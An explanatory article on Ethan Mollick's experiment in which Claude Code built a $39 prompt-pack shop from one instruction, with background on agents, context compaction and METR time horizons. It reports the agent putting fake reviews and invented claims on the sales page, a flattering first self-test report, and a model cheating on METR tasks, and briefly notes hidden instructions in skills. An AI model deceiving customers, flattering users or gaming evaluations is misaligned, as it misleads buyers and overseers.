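# Ethan Mollick's experiment asking Claude Code to build a $1,000-a-month startup

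## Background: Ethan Mollick, Claude Code and the trade in prompts

On 7 January 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, described an experiment with Claude Code in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. Mollick had asked it for an online business that would earn him $1,000 a month without any work on his part, and it built a website selling packs of prompts, which are ready-written instructions for AI chatbots. He wrote that he strongly suspected the shop would have made the money, but he removed the sales link, so it never traded. His background is relevant because his suspicion is a large part of the case that the shop would have succeeded.

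### Mollick and his newsletter

Mollick is an associate professor of management who studies how AI affects work, entrepreneurship and education, and writes about AI for a general audience. He earned his doctorate and MBA at MIT's Sloan School, co-founded a startup before he became an academic, and now advises organisations and co-directs Wharton's Generative AI Labs. His Wharton faculty page, *Ethan Mollick*, lists a 2020 book on the myths that hold back founders and investors, and a course called Vibefounding, in which students learn to direct AI agents and then use them to find an idea, customers and a business model faster.

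Some of Mollick's research bears directly on the experiment. *Sole Survivors*, which he wrote with Jason Greenberg, compared crowdfunded companies that had one founder with those that had several. These companies had raised money from the public, often before their product existed, and had about $358 million in combined revenue. Those with one founder survived longer than those with teams, and earned more than those with two founders. This is mildly encouraging for a one-person business, although a successfully crowdfunded company, unlike a new website, has already found people willing to pay.

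In an experiment with the Boston Consulting Group, Mollick and his co-authors gave some of 758 consultants access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and compared them with consultants who had no AI. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants with access finished 12.2% more tasks, worked about a quarter faster and produced markedly better work. On a task chosen because it was beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The researchers called the uneven limit of the model's abilities a "jagged technological frontier". Two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Building a shop and finding customers for it may well be two such tasks. If so, an AI's success at building a shop is weak evidence that it can find customers.

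Mollick writes for a general audience in his newsletter, *One Useful Thing*. Ng (2024), in a short notice also titled *One Useful Thing*, dates the newsletter's start to November 2022 and describes several posts a month, on subjects from practical workplace advice to speculation about the future. Every post is free to read, and Sidestack's directory entry, *One Useful Thing*, lists more than 300,000 free subscribers. Mollick says in *Welcome to One Useful Thing* that he writes each post himself and asks an AI for comments only after he has a complete draft. The posts are not peer reviewed. His account of the shop is a demonstration in a guide to a new tool, and he did not set it up as a study with a control group or repeated runs.

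The physician Eric Topol writes in the introduction to *Ethan Mollick on AI* (2026), his recorded conversation with Mollick, that Mollick evaluates new models independently and takes no funding from AI companies. Mollick sells books about AI, *Co-Intelligence* (2024) and *Co-Existence* (October 2026), so he gains when readers find the subject important, though not when they prefer one company's product. With 300,000 subscribers, he can also find buyers for a download far more easily than a stranger can, and his sense of what would sell may reflect that.

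### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, one piece at a time. Program code is also text, so a model that can draft a letter can also draft a web page. But a model by itself can only produce text, so somebody has to copy the code into a file, run it, and tell the model what went wrong.

An agent is a language model that takes those steps itself. It uses tools, sees the results and picks its next step, repeating this until it judges the task done. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to add a 10% discount at the checkout. The agent reads the file that calculates the total, adds a line that multiplies the price by 0.9, and runs the program. This produces an error, because the new line uses the name "price" for a number that is named "amount" in the rest of the file. The agent reads the error,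 corrects the name and runs the program again. The total is now correct, so the agent stops. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and describes longer jobs as chains of dozens of such actions.

The error message is the useful part of that story because it gives the agent information that does not depend on its own opinion of its work. Anthropic cautions in its Claude Code glossary that an agent with no test to run is the only judge of when it has finished. Many such tests exist for software. A computer can check in a second whether a page loads or a payment form accepts a card number, but it has no comparable way to find out whether a stranger wants the product.

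The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools and files, passes back the results and manages what the model has in view. In a February 2026 guide to AI products, also on One Useful Thing, Mollick compared it to the harness that lets a horse pull a cart or plough. His point was that the same model that answers questions in a chat window can write and test software for hours inside a fuller harness, so a person who has only tried the chat window has a poor idea of what the model can do. Strictly, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness, but in everyday use, including Mollick's, "Claude Code" means the two together.

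A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Scientific American's *Software is becoming something you speak into existence* likens it to desk space. Anthropic enlarged Claude's window to about 75,000 words in 2023, and by January 2026 Mollick put the usual size at 150,000 words or more. That is longer than most novels, but an agent uses it up quickly because it has to hold the user's requests, every file the agent opens, every screenshot and the harness's standing instructions. On a long job the window fills before the work is done, and Claude Code then has to continue from a summary of its progress.

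### How Claude Code reached people who do not program

Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025 as a limited preview for programmers. It ran in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, in early tests it completed in one pass tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. Anthropic made it generally available that May, with the *Claude 4* models. Mollick used Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, according to its *Release notes*.

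Opus 4.5 was better at long programming jobs than its predecessors and much cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* gives a price for software developers of $5 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and $25 per million output tokens, a third of what Opus 4 had cost in May. The company lifted its special limits on subscribers' use of Opus at the same time. In December it opened its browser extension to all paying subscribers and connected it to Claude Code, so that the agent could build a website and then open it in a browser to see whether it worked. Mollick credited the jump in ability to the combined arrival of models that could work longer alone while catching many of their own mistakes and harnesses that gave them more ways to solve a problem.

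Programmers had a quiet fortnight at the end of the year to try all this. Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding* describes the enthusiasm that spread through the AI world over the holidays. It quotes Jaana Dogan, a senior engineer at Google, who gave Claude Code a description of a problem and got back in an hour what Dogan's team had built the year before. Nolan (2026) retold the story for Fortune on 24 January, in *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, and wrote that the hour had produced "a year's worth of work". That is a stronger claim, since what the team built the year before may not have taken a full year.

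Non-programmers also took notice in the same weeks. Lee (2026), in *How shifting risk to users makes Claude Code more powerful*, dates the change to the holidays, when word spread that the tool was a general-purpose agent with a misleading name. People could try it on anything they did with files and a browser. Nolan mentions users with no programming background who had it book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Olson (2026), in *Claude Is Taking the AI World by Storm*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that converts called themselves "Claude-pilled". On 12 January Anthropic released Cowork, a friendlier version for office work, to serve these new users. A small team had built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code.

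The most detailed account from a non-programmer is Platformer's *Claude Code for writers*, by a technology columnist who discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. He used Claude Code to make a personal website in about an hour. It then took less than half an hour to turn 818 back issues of his newsletter into an archive he could question in plain English. The agent also made odd choices and errors that he had to correct, and adding a blog to the site took half a day.

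These accounts all come from people who were impressed enough to write them, and nobody was counting the users who gave up. The archive, the tax return and the tomato monitor were also each made for the person who asked for it, who could tell at once whether it was any good. Mollick made his request in the middle of the craze, but he asked for a product that would have to please strangers.

Mollick named two rivals that worked in a similar way to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3. The Platformer columnist expected either to build software of similar quality. As of December 2026, several stronger generations of models have followed, and Anthropic's latest are the two announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

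### Prompt packs

A prompt is the text a user writes to tell a chatbot what to do. It can run from a single line to a hundred pages. A typical short one might ask the chatbot to act as an editor at a trade magazine, cut a press release to 150 words, keep every figure and list any claim that lacks a source. A prompt pack is a downloadable file of dozens or hundreds of prompts, usually sorted by occupation or task. The likely buyer uses chatbots at work, gets mediocre answers and would rather pay once for prompts than learn to write them by trial and error. Claude Code pitched Mollick's shop at professional users and charged $39 for 500 prompts, just under eight cents each.

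The wording of a prompt can make a real difference to a model's output. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Lennart Meincke, Mollick and Christian Terwiesch had GPT-4 think up new products for college students, priced under $50. The model's ideas were less varied than those of groups of people when it was given various ordinary prompts, but a prompt that led it to work through the problem in steps brought the variety close to the human level. So a good prompt may be valuable to a buyer, at least with a model of that age. It is hard to sell, though, because its value lies entirely in the text, and anyone with a copy can use it without paying the seller.

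Making a prompt pack costs next to nothing. A chatbot can write the prompts, Claude Code needed a subscription of at least $20 a month, and extra copies of the file are free. But a customer can forward the file to a whole office, and a competitor can buy one pack, have a model reword it and sell it for less the same day. There are also many free alternatives, some of them Mollick's own. In his newsletter, he points readers to free prompts compiled by the Generative AI Labs at Wharton, and several of his papers on teaching include prompts.

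The GPT-4 study also raises the possibility of crowding. If a model's ideas resemble one another, many people who ask an agent for an easy online business may get much the same suggestion, and their shops will compete. GPT-4 is a far older model than Opus 4.5, so the study gives a reason to expect crowding but doesn't measure it.

A seller can still charge for the assurance that somebody tried a great many prompts and kept the ones that worked. Buyers cannot check this before they pay, because once they have read the prompts they no longer need to buy them. They have to rely on the product description and customer reviews on the sales page, and a new shop has no reviews yet.

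## The experiment: one instruction, 74 minutes and a working shop

Claude Code settled on a prompt pack after Mollick typed one instruction and answered three multiple-choice questions. He then left it alone until it gave him a program to run. Almost everything known about the run comes from two paragraphs of a post in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, and from a reply he wrote to a reader. The first paragraph describes the run, and the later one covers a test of the finished site.

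### The instruction

Mollick asked Claude Code to come up with a web-based or software-based startup idea that would make him $1,000 a month, and to carry it out. His part would be to run "some program you give me once". He said that he should not need to know how to code, and that the agent should make sure everything worked well.

Claude Code could test the software as it went along, but testing the income would have required customers and a month of sales, so "works well" could only mean that the software worked.

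Mollick gave no budget, subject or intended customers, and set no rule about what the agent could claim in its advertising. Nearly three weeks later, his *Management as AI superpower* listed what a good written brief tells the person or AI doing the work: the aim and the reason for it, the limits of their authority, what finished work looks like, what to deliver along the way and what to check before reporting back. His instruction for the shop gave the aim and loosely described the finished product. It set no limits on the agent's authority, and the resulting site carried invented marketing claims.

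### From three questions to a live site

Claude Code has a built-in tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions. A commenter on One Useful Thing recommended letting it interview the user until it has a full specification. In this run it stopped after three questions. Mollick does not spell out the questions or his answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the idea was the agent's. He made a large part of the choice himself if one question offered a list of product types and he picked digital downloads, but almost none of it if the questions were about colours and page layout. In his account, the AI "decided" he should sell sets of 500 prompts to professional users for $39.

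Mollick then gave Claude Code no further input for 74 minutes, while it produced hundreds of files of code and prompts. Five hundred prompts in that time comes to one every nine seconds, even if it spent no time on the website. A model can write that fast, but it would have had little time to test each prompt on a chatbot and discard the bad ones, which is the work a buyer has most reason to pay for. Mollick does not assess the prompts in his post. A commenter on One Useful Thing asked whether they were any good, adding that there are many bad prompt collections.

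When the agent finished, it gave Mollick one file. He ran it, and it created the website and published it online. The sales link worked and, according to Mollick, would have collected money. He removed that link and gave his readers the site's address.

A website normally needs an account with a hosting company, and a payment link needs one with a payment company, usually in the name of the person who will receive the money. Mollick does not say whether he already had both accounts or opened them for the experiment. For somebody starting from nothing, opening them could easily take longer than typing the instruction. Mollick also does not say how he knew that the payment link worked, for instance whether he bought a pack himself.

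### The browser test

Once the site was live, Mollick asked Claude Code to test it as several kinds of customer and write him a report. The agent took control of his web browser and scrolled through the site as a person would. Its first report was fairly favourable. Mollick knew that models are prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, so he asked for a more critical report. He thought the second report, which identified the fake reviews, did a better job of finding the site's problems. He said he could easily have told the agent to carry out its own suggestions, but he does not report doing so.

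The agent could use the browser to check whether a page opened and what was on it, but the customers were imaginary. The same model had written the sales page, played the shoppers and judged the result, and it could not learn from browsing whether a real marketing manager would pay $39. The tone of the two reports is weak evidence too, because Mollick got a harsh report by asking for one. The second report was useful because it contained a specific finding that he could confirm by looking at the page.

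Commenters on Mollick's later essay suggested ways to automate this kind of review. One shared a prompt that has the agent play ten of the world's best advertising experts, score a page out of 100 and keep revising it until the average is above 90. Another preferred having a second model criticize the first one's work. The second model might well have caught the fake reviews in Mollick's shop before he asked. The panel of experts seems riskier because, when one model both writes and scores the page, the score can rise without the page improving.

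Another of Mollick's projects shows how an agent's own testing can differ from a stranger's experience. Claude Code made him a 1980s-style adventure game, including the art, from one prompt. After two more prompts, it tested the game and put it online. A player later commented that the game's well seemed broken and that they had been trying "relentlessly" to lower something into it or get into the garden shed. It may just have been a hard puzzle, but a paying customer who got stuck like this would still write in for help, and somebody would have to reply.

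### What Mollick did himself

Mollick reports six actions of his own.

| Mollick's action | When | Did the shop need it to go online? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the instruction | Before the build | Yes |
| Answered three multiple-choice questions | Before the build | Yes, since the agent asked |
| Ran the file | After the 74 minutes | Yes |
| Asked for a test by imagined customers | After the launch | No |
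| Asked for a harsher report | After the first report | No |
| Removed the sales link | After the launch | No, this closed the shop |

"No work from him" is nearly accurate for the build. Mollick had already allowed for running one program, and answering three multiple-choice questions cannot have taken long. Explaining the same website to a freelance developer would have taken far longer.

Mollick had asked for a monthly income, which takes more than a website. Somebody has to attract visitors, answer complaints, issue refunds, fix whatever breaks and handle taxes. Mollick closed the shop before any of these jobs came up, so nobody knows how many of them Claude Code could have done.

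His experience also mattered more than the table suggests. He knew enough to distrust the first report, which a newcomer to AI might have accepted. He also read the sales page, saw that its claims were false and stopped the sale, which was the only decision in the run that protected people outside it. An owner who only ran the file would have had no reason to read the page, and the shop would have opened with its fake reviews.

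### How much one run can show

Mollick did not publish a transcript of the session, so outsiders cannot see which other business ideas the agent considered, what errors it ran into or how it recovered from them. He also does not say what the run cost, which subscription he had or how much of its allowance the shop used. The cost is probably small compared with $1,000, but it would matter more to someone who planned to launch shop after shop until one sold something.

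Mollick does not report that anyone inspected the shop's code. In the same post he describes a game about the rise and fall of civilisations, which Claude Code was building for him as he wrote, and says he is sure a competent programmer would find problems in it. Flaws in a shop could be more serious than flaws in a game, because they could let visitors download the product for free or expose customers' details. Nobody bought anything, so there is no evidence from customers, but readers could open the site and see for themselves that it existed.

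He also describes only one run. A single success proves that an agent can build a working shop from such an instruction, but it is poor evidence of how often one will. Mollick should have expected his result if Claude Code's success rate is 90%, but he was moderately lucky if it is 30%. By the usual 95% standard, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, because at any higher rate a success would turn up more than one time in 20. Ten successes in ten attempts would rule out rates below about 74%, since 0.74 to the tenth power is roughly 0.05.

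This calculation assumes that Mollick would have reported the attempt however it turned out. People tend to publish the runs that work, and he does not say whether this was his first try. At a success rate of 20%, five tries would give about a two-in-three chance of at least one working shop. There is no sign that Mollick made repeated attempts. He wrote that work on the civilisation game went smoothly through a series of demanding requests, whereas earlier tools had got stuck or gone in circles. A commenter who regularly used several coding agents also found that Opus 4.5 could go an hour or more without a really foolish mistake. These reports make it more likely that the shop was a typical result, although neither person was keeping count.

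All of this concerns success at building a website. There were no attempts to earn $1,000 a month, so even the 5% floor does not apply to that goal.

### From a strong suspicion to "I honestly don't know"

Mollick wrote that he strongly suspected he would have made the money if he had ignored his conscience and sold the packs. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, agreed that the shop could earn it for an owner who did not mind ripping people off. Dave Karpf, an internet scholar who had not yet used Claude Code, accepted its abilities for the sake of argument and predicted that any such income would come from novelty and would not last. Some of Mollick's readers were more doubtful. One thought it unlikely that anyone but Mollick could make $1,000 a month from such a site, and another would have been surprised if it had made anything.

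Mollick answered the first of these readers with "I honestly don't know". He pointed out that many people make money from prompt packs and classes, and that the target required few sales (26 a month), but he agreed that success was not certain. He added that Claude had proposed an elaborate marketing strategy, which he had left out of the post but thought would have improved the shop's chances.

The reply is much weaker than the claim in the post, and it fits the evidence better. The marketing strategy does not change this much. Mollick has not published it, so nobody else can judge it, and he says Claude proposed it, which suggests that it was only a plan. It would support his original suspicion if Claude Code could have carried it out with no budget and no help, but if Mollick had to place the advertisements or write to his subscribers himself, the income would have required his work.

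In the same reply he said the specifics mattered less than the fact that "a capability threshold" was being crossed. The run supports this claim much better than it supports the claim about money. From a few sentences by Mollick, who had said he should not need to code, Claude Code produced a live website that could take payments. His evidence that older tools could not have done this is his own experience with them. He does not report testing it directly by giving the same instruction to a model from a year earlier.

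One commenter proposed testing the money claim too. Claude would build a new site, with no lies there or in the marketing, and try to sell through AI Village, an online project in which agents work in teams. The commenter was especially keen to try this if Mollick believed agents could reach $1,000 a month under those conditions.

### Startups in four days

Mollick had more evidence by 27 January, when he published *Management as AI superpower*. He had just taught an experimental class at the University of Pennsylvania in which students had four days to create a startup from scratch. Most were executive MBA students who worked as doctors, managers or company leaders, and few had ever written code. They built prototypes with Claude Code and Google's Antigravity, and used the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for ideas, market research, pitches and financial models.

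Mollick estimated that the students got about ten times as far towards a real startup as earlier classes had in a whole semester without AI. Most of the prototypes had a working core feature, where he might once have expected sample screens. He also thought the students gained from being able to change direction easily, since most young companies have to do so once they learn what the market wants. With a couple of exceptions, the products were not yet fully operational, and he does not mention any sales. The tenfold figure is an informed impression from someone who has taught entrepreneurship for about 15 years and seen thousands of startup ideas, but it has no comparison group behind it.

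Blank (2026), another teacher, describes seeing something similar that spring in *AI and Teaching*. Teams in the class used to spend ten weeks interviewing potential customers and building simple versions of a product to test on them. In the first week of the 2026 class, students used Claude Code and other AI tools to do what would previously have taken a large development team. The old course began by asking customers what problems they had. Claude Code skipped this step when it built Mollick's shop, and the customers it later imagined could not make up for that.

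Mollick found his students' ideas far more diverse than usual. This is a little surprising, because his earlier study found GPT-4's product ideas less varied than people's. The students may have supplied the variety, since they came from many different jobs. One commenter on the essay found the ideas generic and argued that the real barrier for such businesses was the cost of marketing, which faster building doesn't reduce. Another asked how many of the businesses could be defended, since someone else could copy anything good in less than a month.

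### Delegation as a management skill

Mollick attributed the students' success to their knowing how to manage. They could define a problem in their own field, say what they wanted delivered and recognise when a financial model or a medical report was wrong. He already held this view before the shop. On 4 January the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted his recent remark that "managing agents is really a management problem" of setting goals, providing context, dividing up tasks and giving feedback.

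The shop is an odd illustration of this argument, because Mollick did very little managing. He gave Claude Code a goal and almost no context, and gave feedback only after the site was live. He writes in the essay that an agent can do impressive work from a vague request when the user doesn't need anything specific, which helps reconcile the argument with the experiment. He would have accepted any adventure game, and apparently almost any business, but customers are more particular. A commenter who had run a software company alone for a year, with Claude Code as the whole engineering team, could spot the agent's mistakes in seconds in a field where they had 20 years of experience, but took far longer to check its marketing copy.

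Mollick also gives a rule for deciding when to delegate. It depends on how long the task would take a person (H), how long it takes to instruct the AI, wait for it and check its work (A), and the probability that the result is good enough (p). Someone who tries the AI once, and does the task by hand if it fails, spends A hours every time and another H hours when it fails. The average is A + (1 − p) × H, which is less than the H hours of working alone whenever A is less than p × H. A one-hour task that takes half an hour to delegate and check is therefore worth delegating only if the AI succeeds more than half the time.

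He illustrates the rule with GDPval, an OpenAI study in which experienced professionals and AI models did the same tasks and other experts judged the results. The tasks took the professionals seven hours on average, and checking the AI's work took about one hour. The best versions of GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals 72% of the time. If the professionals try the AI first and redo the other 28% of tasks themselves, they spend an average of 1 + 0.28 × 7, or about three hours, per task, saving four. Mollick puts the saving at three hours, which would allow roughly another hour for writing the request and waiting.

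The rule works well for building a shop. A website like Mollick's would probably take a person days to build, and the owner can check in minutes whether it loads and takes payments, so delegating is worthwhile even if the agent often fails. The rule is much less helpful for the business as a whole, because one run gives hardly any information about p, and checking whether a single attempt earns $1,000 a month requires keeping the shop open for at least a month.

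Mollick has since delegated larger jobs in much the same way. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's new Claude Fable would work for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long. It also made him games from a single vague prompt and a couple of follow-up remarks such as "make it better". For the charts in his October post, *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a couple of sentences of suggestions, had it produce many versions and picked the ones he liked. Claude also corrected his arithmetic, since he had planned to call the post "28 months on the exponential".

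## How Claude Code worked alone for 74 minutes, and how unusual that was

An agent that works for more than an hour usually handles more text than its model can keep in view. In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes in general terms several ways Claude Code's harness gets around this limit, but he does not say which ones the agent used to build the shop.

### When the context window fills up

Suppose an agent with a context window of 150,000 words is building a shop like Mollick's. The figures below are invented, but they show what fills the window.

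| What enters the window | Words |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions from the harness, and the user's request | 10,000 |
| 500 prompts of 150 words each | 75,000 |
| Code for the website, 20 files of 1,000 words each | 20,000 |
| Files the agent opens again to correct | 15,000 |
| Error messages and test results | 10,000 |
| 20 screenshots, each taking as much room as 1,000 words | 20,000 |
| Total | 150,000 |

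The context window is now full, and the agent still has to publish the site. In a long chat, ChatGPT would lose the oldest messages and continue from the recent ones. That rarely matters in casual conversation, but an agent that lost the details of how its checkout page worked while writing the download page could easily break the link between them.

When the window fills, Claude Code uses compaction. It stops, writes notes on what it has done and where it got to, clears the window and starts again from the notes. Mollick compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on his tattoos. If the notes in the example come to 2,000 words, the agent resumes with 12,000 words in the window, including the standing instructions, and has room for another 138,000. It can repeat this each time the window fills, so a job can go on for hours.

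The files are safe because they are on the user's disk, where the agent can reopen them. Anything that existed only in the conversation is lost unless the notes include it. For example, the agent might discover that its first payment button does not work on phones and replace it. If the notes record only that the payment page is finished, the agent may bring the old button back when it tidies the page later.

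The prompts are a harder case. An agent that has written 300 of them before compaction no longer has them in its context, so it may write some of them again. It can check by opening the files, but 300 prompts take up 45,000 words, almost a third of the new context window. It may also see no reason to check, since duplicate prompts don't stop the website from loading, and a customer would be the first to notice them.

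Mollick writes that the notes give Claude everything it needs to keep going. That probably overstates what a summary so much shorter than the original can preserve, although he reports no mistakes caused by the notes.

Mollick saw the context window fill while Claude Code was testing the finished site as imaginary customers. It may also have filled during the build, but he doesn't mention it. His post is therefore good evidence that an agent can continue after compaction, but it doesn't show that the 74-minute run depended on it. The whole build could have fitted into one window if most of the "hundreds" of files were short, perhaps with a single prompt in each.

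### Skills, subagents and connections to other products

Instructions also take up space in the context window, so an agent that kept a manual open for every kind of job would have little left for the job itself. Claude Code therefore uses skills, which are sets of written instructions, along with any tools they call for, that the agent opens only when it decides it needs them. Twenty manuals of 5,000 words would fill two thirds of a 150,000-word window. With only a 50-word description of each, they would take up 1,000 words until the agent opened one.

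People write skills in plain language, so someone who cannot program can make one, and Claude can help. The developer Jesse Vincent has released a free collection of skills that guides Claude Code through a software project, from brainstorming and planning to testing. Such a collection can help when a request lacks detail. Mollick's instruction for the shop contained no plan, and an agent with a planning skill could have written one before coding.

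A subagent is a separate agent that the main one starts for a particular job, with its own instructions and context window. Suppose the main agent needs the prices of competing prompt packs. A subagent could read 40 sales pages of 2,000 words each and send back a 500-word summary, which would add 500 words to the main agent's context window instead of 80,000. But the main agent never sees the pages, so if the subagent misreads a price, the mistake can end up in the business plan.

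Mollick had built subagents for research and for creating images. The main agent can give easy tasks to a cheaper, faster model and run several subagents at once. If five subagents each wrote 100 of the prompts in the prompt pack, they would have about 44 seconds per prompt instead of nine, enough to quickly test some of them. They would not see one another's work, though, so the main agent would have to check for repeats.

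The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting agents to other companies' products. A company that supports it can give any AI agent access to its service, with instructions for using it. Mollick mentions connections from scientific publishers, which let an agent look up papers, and from payment companies, which let it analyse financial data. After the launch, the owner of a prompt shop could use a payment company's connection to ask the agent how many packs had sold that week.

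Mollick says he "only used Claude Code for coding" when it built the shop, and he describes the browser as a later addition for the customer test. The browser's screenshots of the shop's pages probably helped fill the context window during that test.

### What the agent can reach

Claude Code works on the user's computer, where it can read and create files, run the programs it writes and use the web through the user's browser. Mollick warns that it might delete files it shouldn't, run code with unintended consequences or access sensitive data in the browser. He advises people to make backups, give it its own folder and keep it away from anything they can't risk losing. A skill written by a stranger can also contain hidden instructions, so it is safer to install only those from people the user trusts.

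As a safeguard, Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains. Mollick gave no input for 74 minutes, so he must have allowed the agent to act without asking, at least for the kinds of action the build required. With the default settings, the same model on the same job would have stopped within minutes to wait for him, so the length of the run partly reflects how much he was willing to allow.

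This is a reasonable choice for a hobby project in its own folder. It is riskier when the agent will publish something, because a mistake can reach other people before the owner sees it. Mollick kept one check, perhaps unintentionally, by asking for a program that he would run himself, so nothing went online until he ran it.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how large a task an AI can handle. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates for tasks where it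 has no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

METR plots the agent's success against the length of the tasks and fits a curve through the results. The curve is close to 100% for very short tasks and falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also gives the length at which it crosses 80%, which is always much shorter.

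METR's first figure for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest it had measured at the time. The 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than 20, and few of the tasks were long enough to narrow it. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026) that January, wrote of having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A week later METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In March METR (2026) explained a correction to its calculations that had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

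The 80% figure in the first row of the table comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The other rows come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes them from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 27 min |
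| Claude Opus 4.5, larger suite | 4.9 h | 2.7 to 10.4 h | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2, larger suite | 5.9 h | 3.3 to 13.6 h | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, larger suite | 12.0 h | 5.3 to 60.6 h | 70 min |

The 50% figure for Opus 4.5 hardly changed between the two suites, but the 80% figure nearly doubled. The 80% figure is therefore less settled, yet an owner who wants to leave an agent alone needs that figure or a stricter one.

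The 50% and 80% horizons together determine the whole curve. METR assumes that the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) are (h/t)^k, where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply the curve falls. On the larger suite, Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so k is about 0.77. The curve then gives Opus 4.5 a 74% chance of success on a 74-minute task, 41% at eight hours and 29% at 16 hours.

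If a freelance developer would need two full working days to build Mollick's website, the last figure applies, and Mollick was somewhat lucky that his run succeeded. But that figure is an average over many different tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Websites are a very common kind of program, so Opus 4.5 may be much better at them than at METR's other tasks of the same length, and a person who repeated Mollick's instruction ten times might well get ten working shops.

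Other researchers have checked METR's calculations. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons for 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. For tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AIs hardly rose, so going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, rising by 28% to 47% when the calculation included people's failed attempts. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's figure, including the five hours for Opus 4.5.

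### The newest measurements

Models soon reached the limit of what the suite could reliably measure. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By 5 March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the guess was much too low. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. The Decoder notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

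METR (2026) found in June that its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

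METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is dated 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier figure of 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, which would reach 39 hours after three doublings, or just under 11 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

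### Why 74 minutes is not a 74-minute task

Mollick's 74 minutes can't be compared directly with the 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, because the 4.9 hours refer to how long a person would take, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up. If Claude Code worked five times as fast as a developer, it did about six hours of human work, somewhat more than the 4.9 hours at which METR would expect it to fail half the time.

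The fivefold speed is only an assumption. An agent can also spend an hour going in circles or waiting for a slow program to finish, so a long run doesn't necessarily mean much progress. A faster model would finish the same shop sooner but look less impressive if judged by the length of its run. The size and quality of the shop are better evidence of what Claude Code can do than the time it took.

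The prompt pack makes the comparison harder still. A person who spent five minutes on each of 500 prompts would need almost 42 hours, far more than the horizon of Opus 4.5. But by METR's rule, the pack is a five-minute task done 500 times. METR's tasks are single pieces of work that are hard to divide, and it would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, for example, as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The website is more like the long tasks in METR's suite because its parts have to work together, and debugging one part can reveal a problem in another.

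Claude Code chose a product that suits an agent's strengths, because it could produce most of what it was selling in small, independent pieces, and a poor prompt early on would not spoil later ones. Mollick does not explain why it chose prompts, and it may have been imitating the many people who already sell them. A business that depended on one large, intricate program would have been a harder test of how well it could work alone for a long time.

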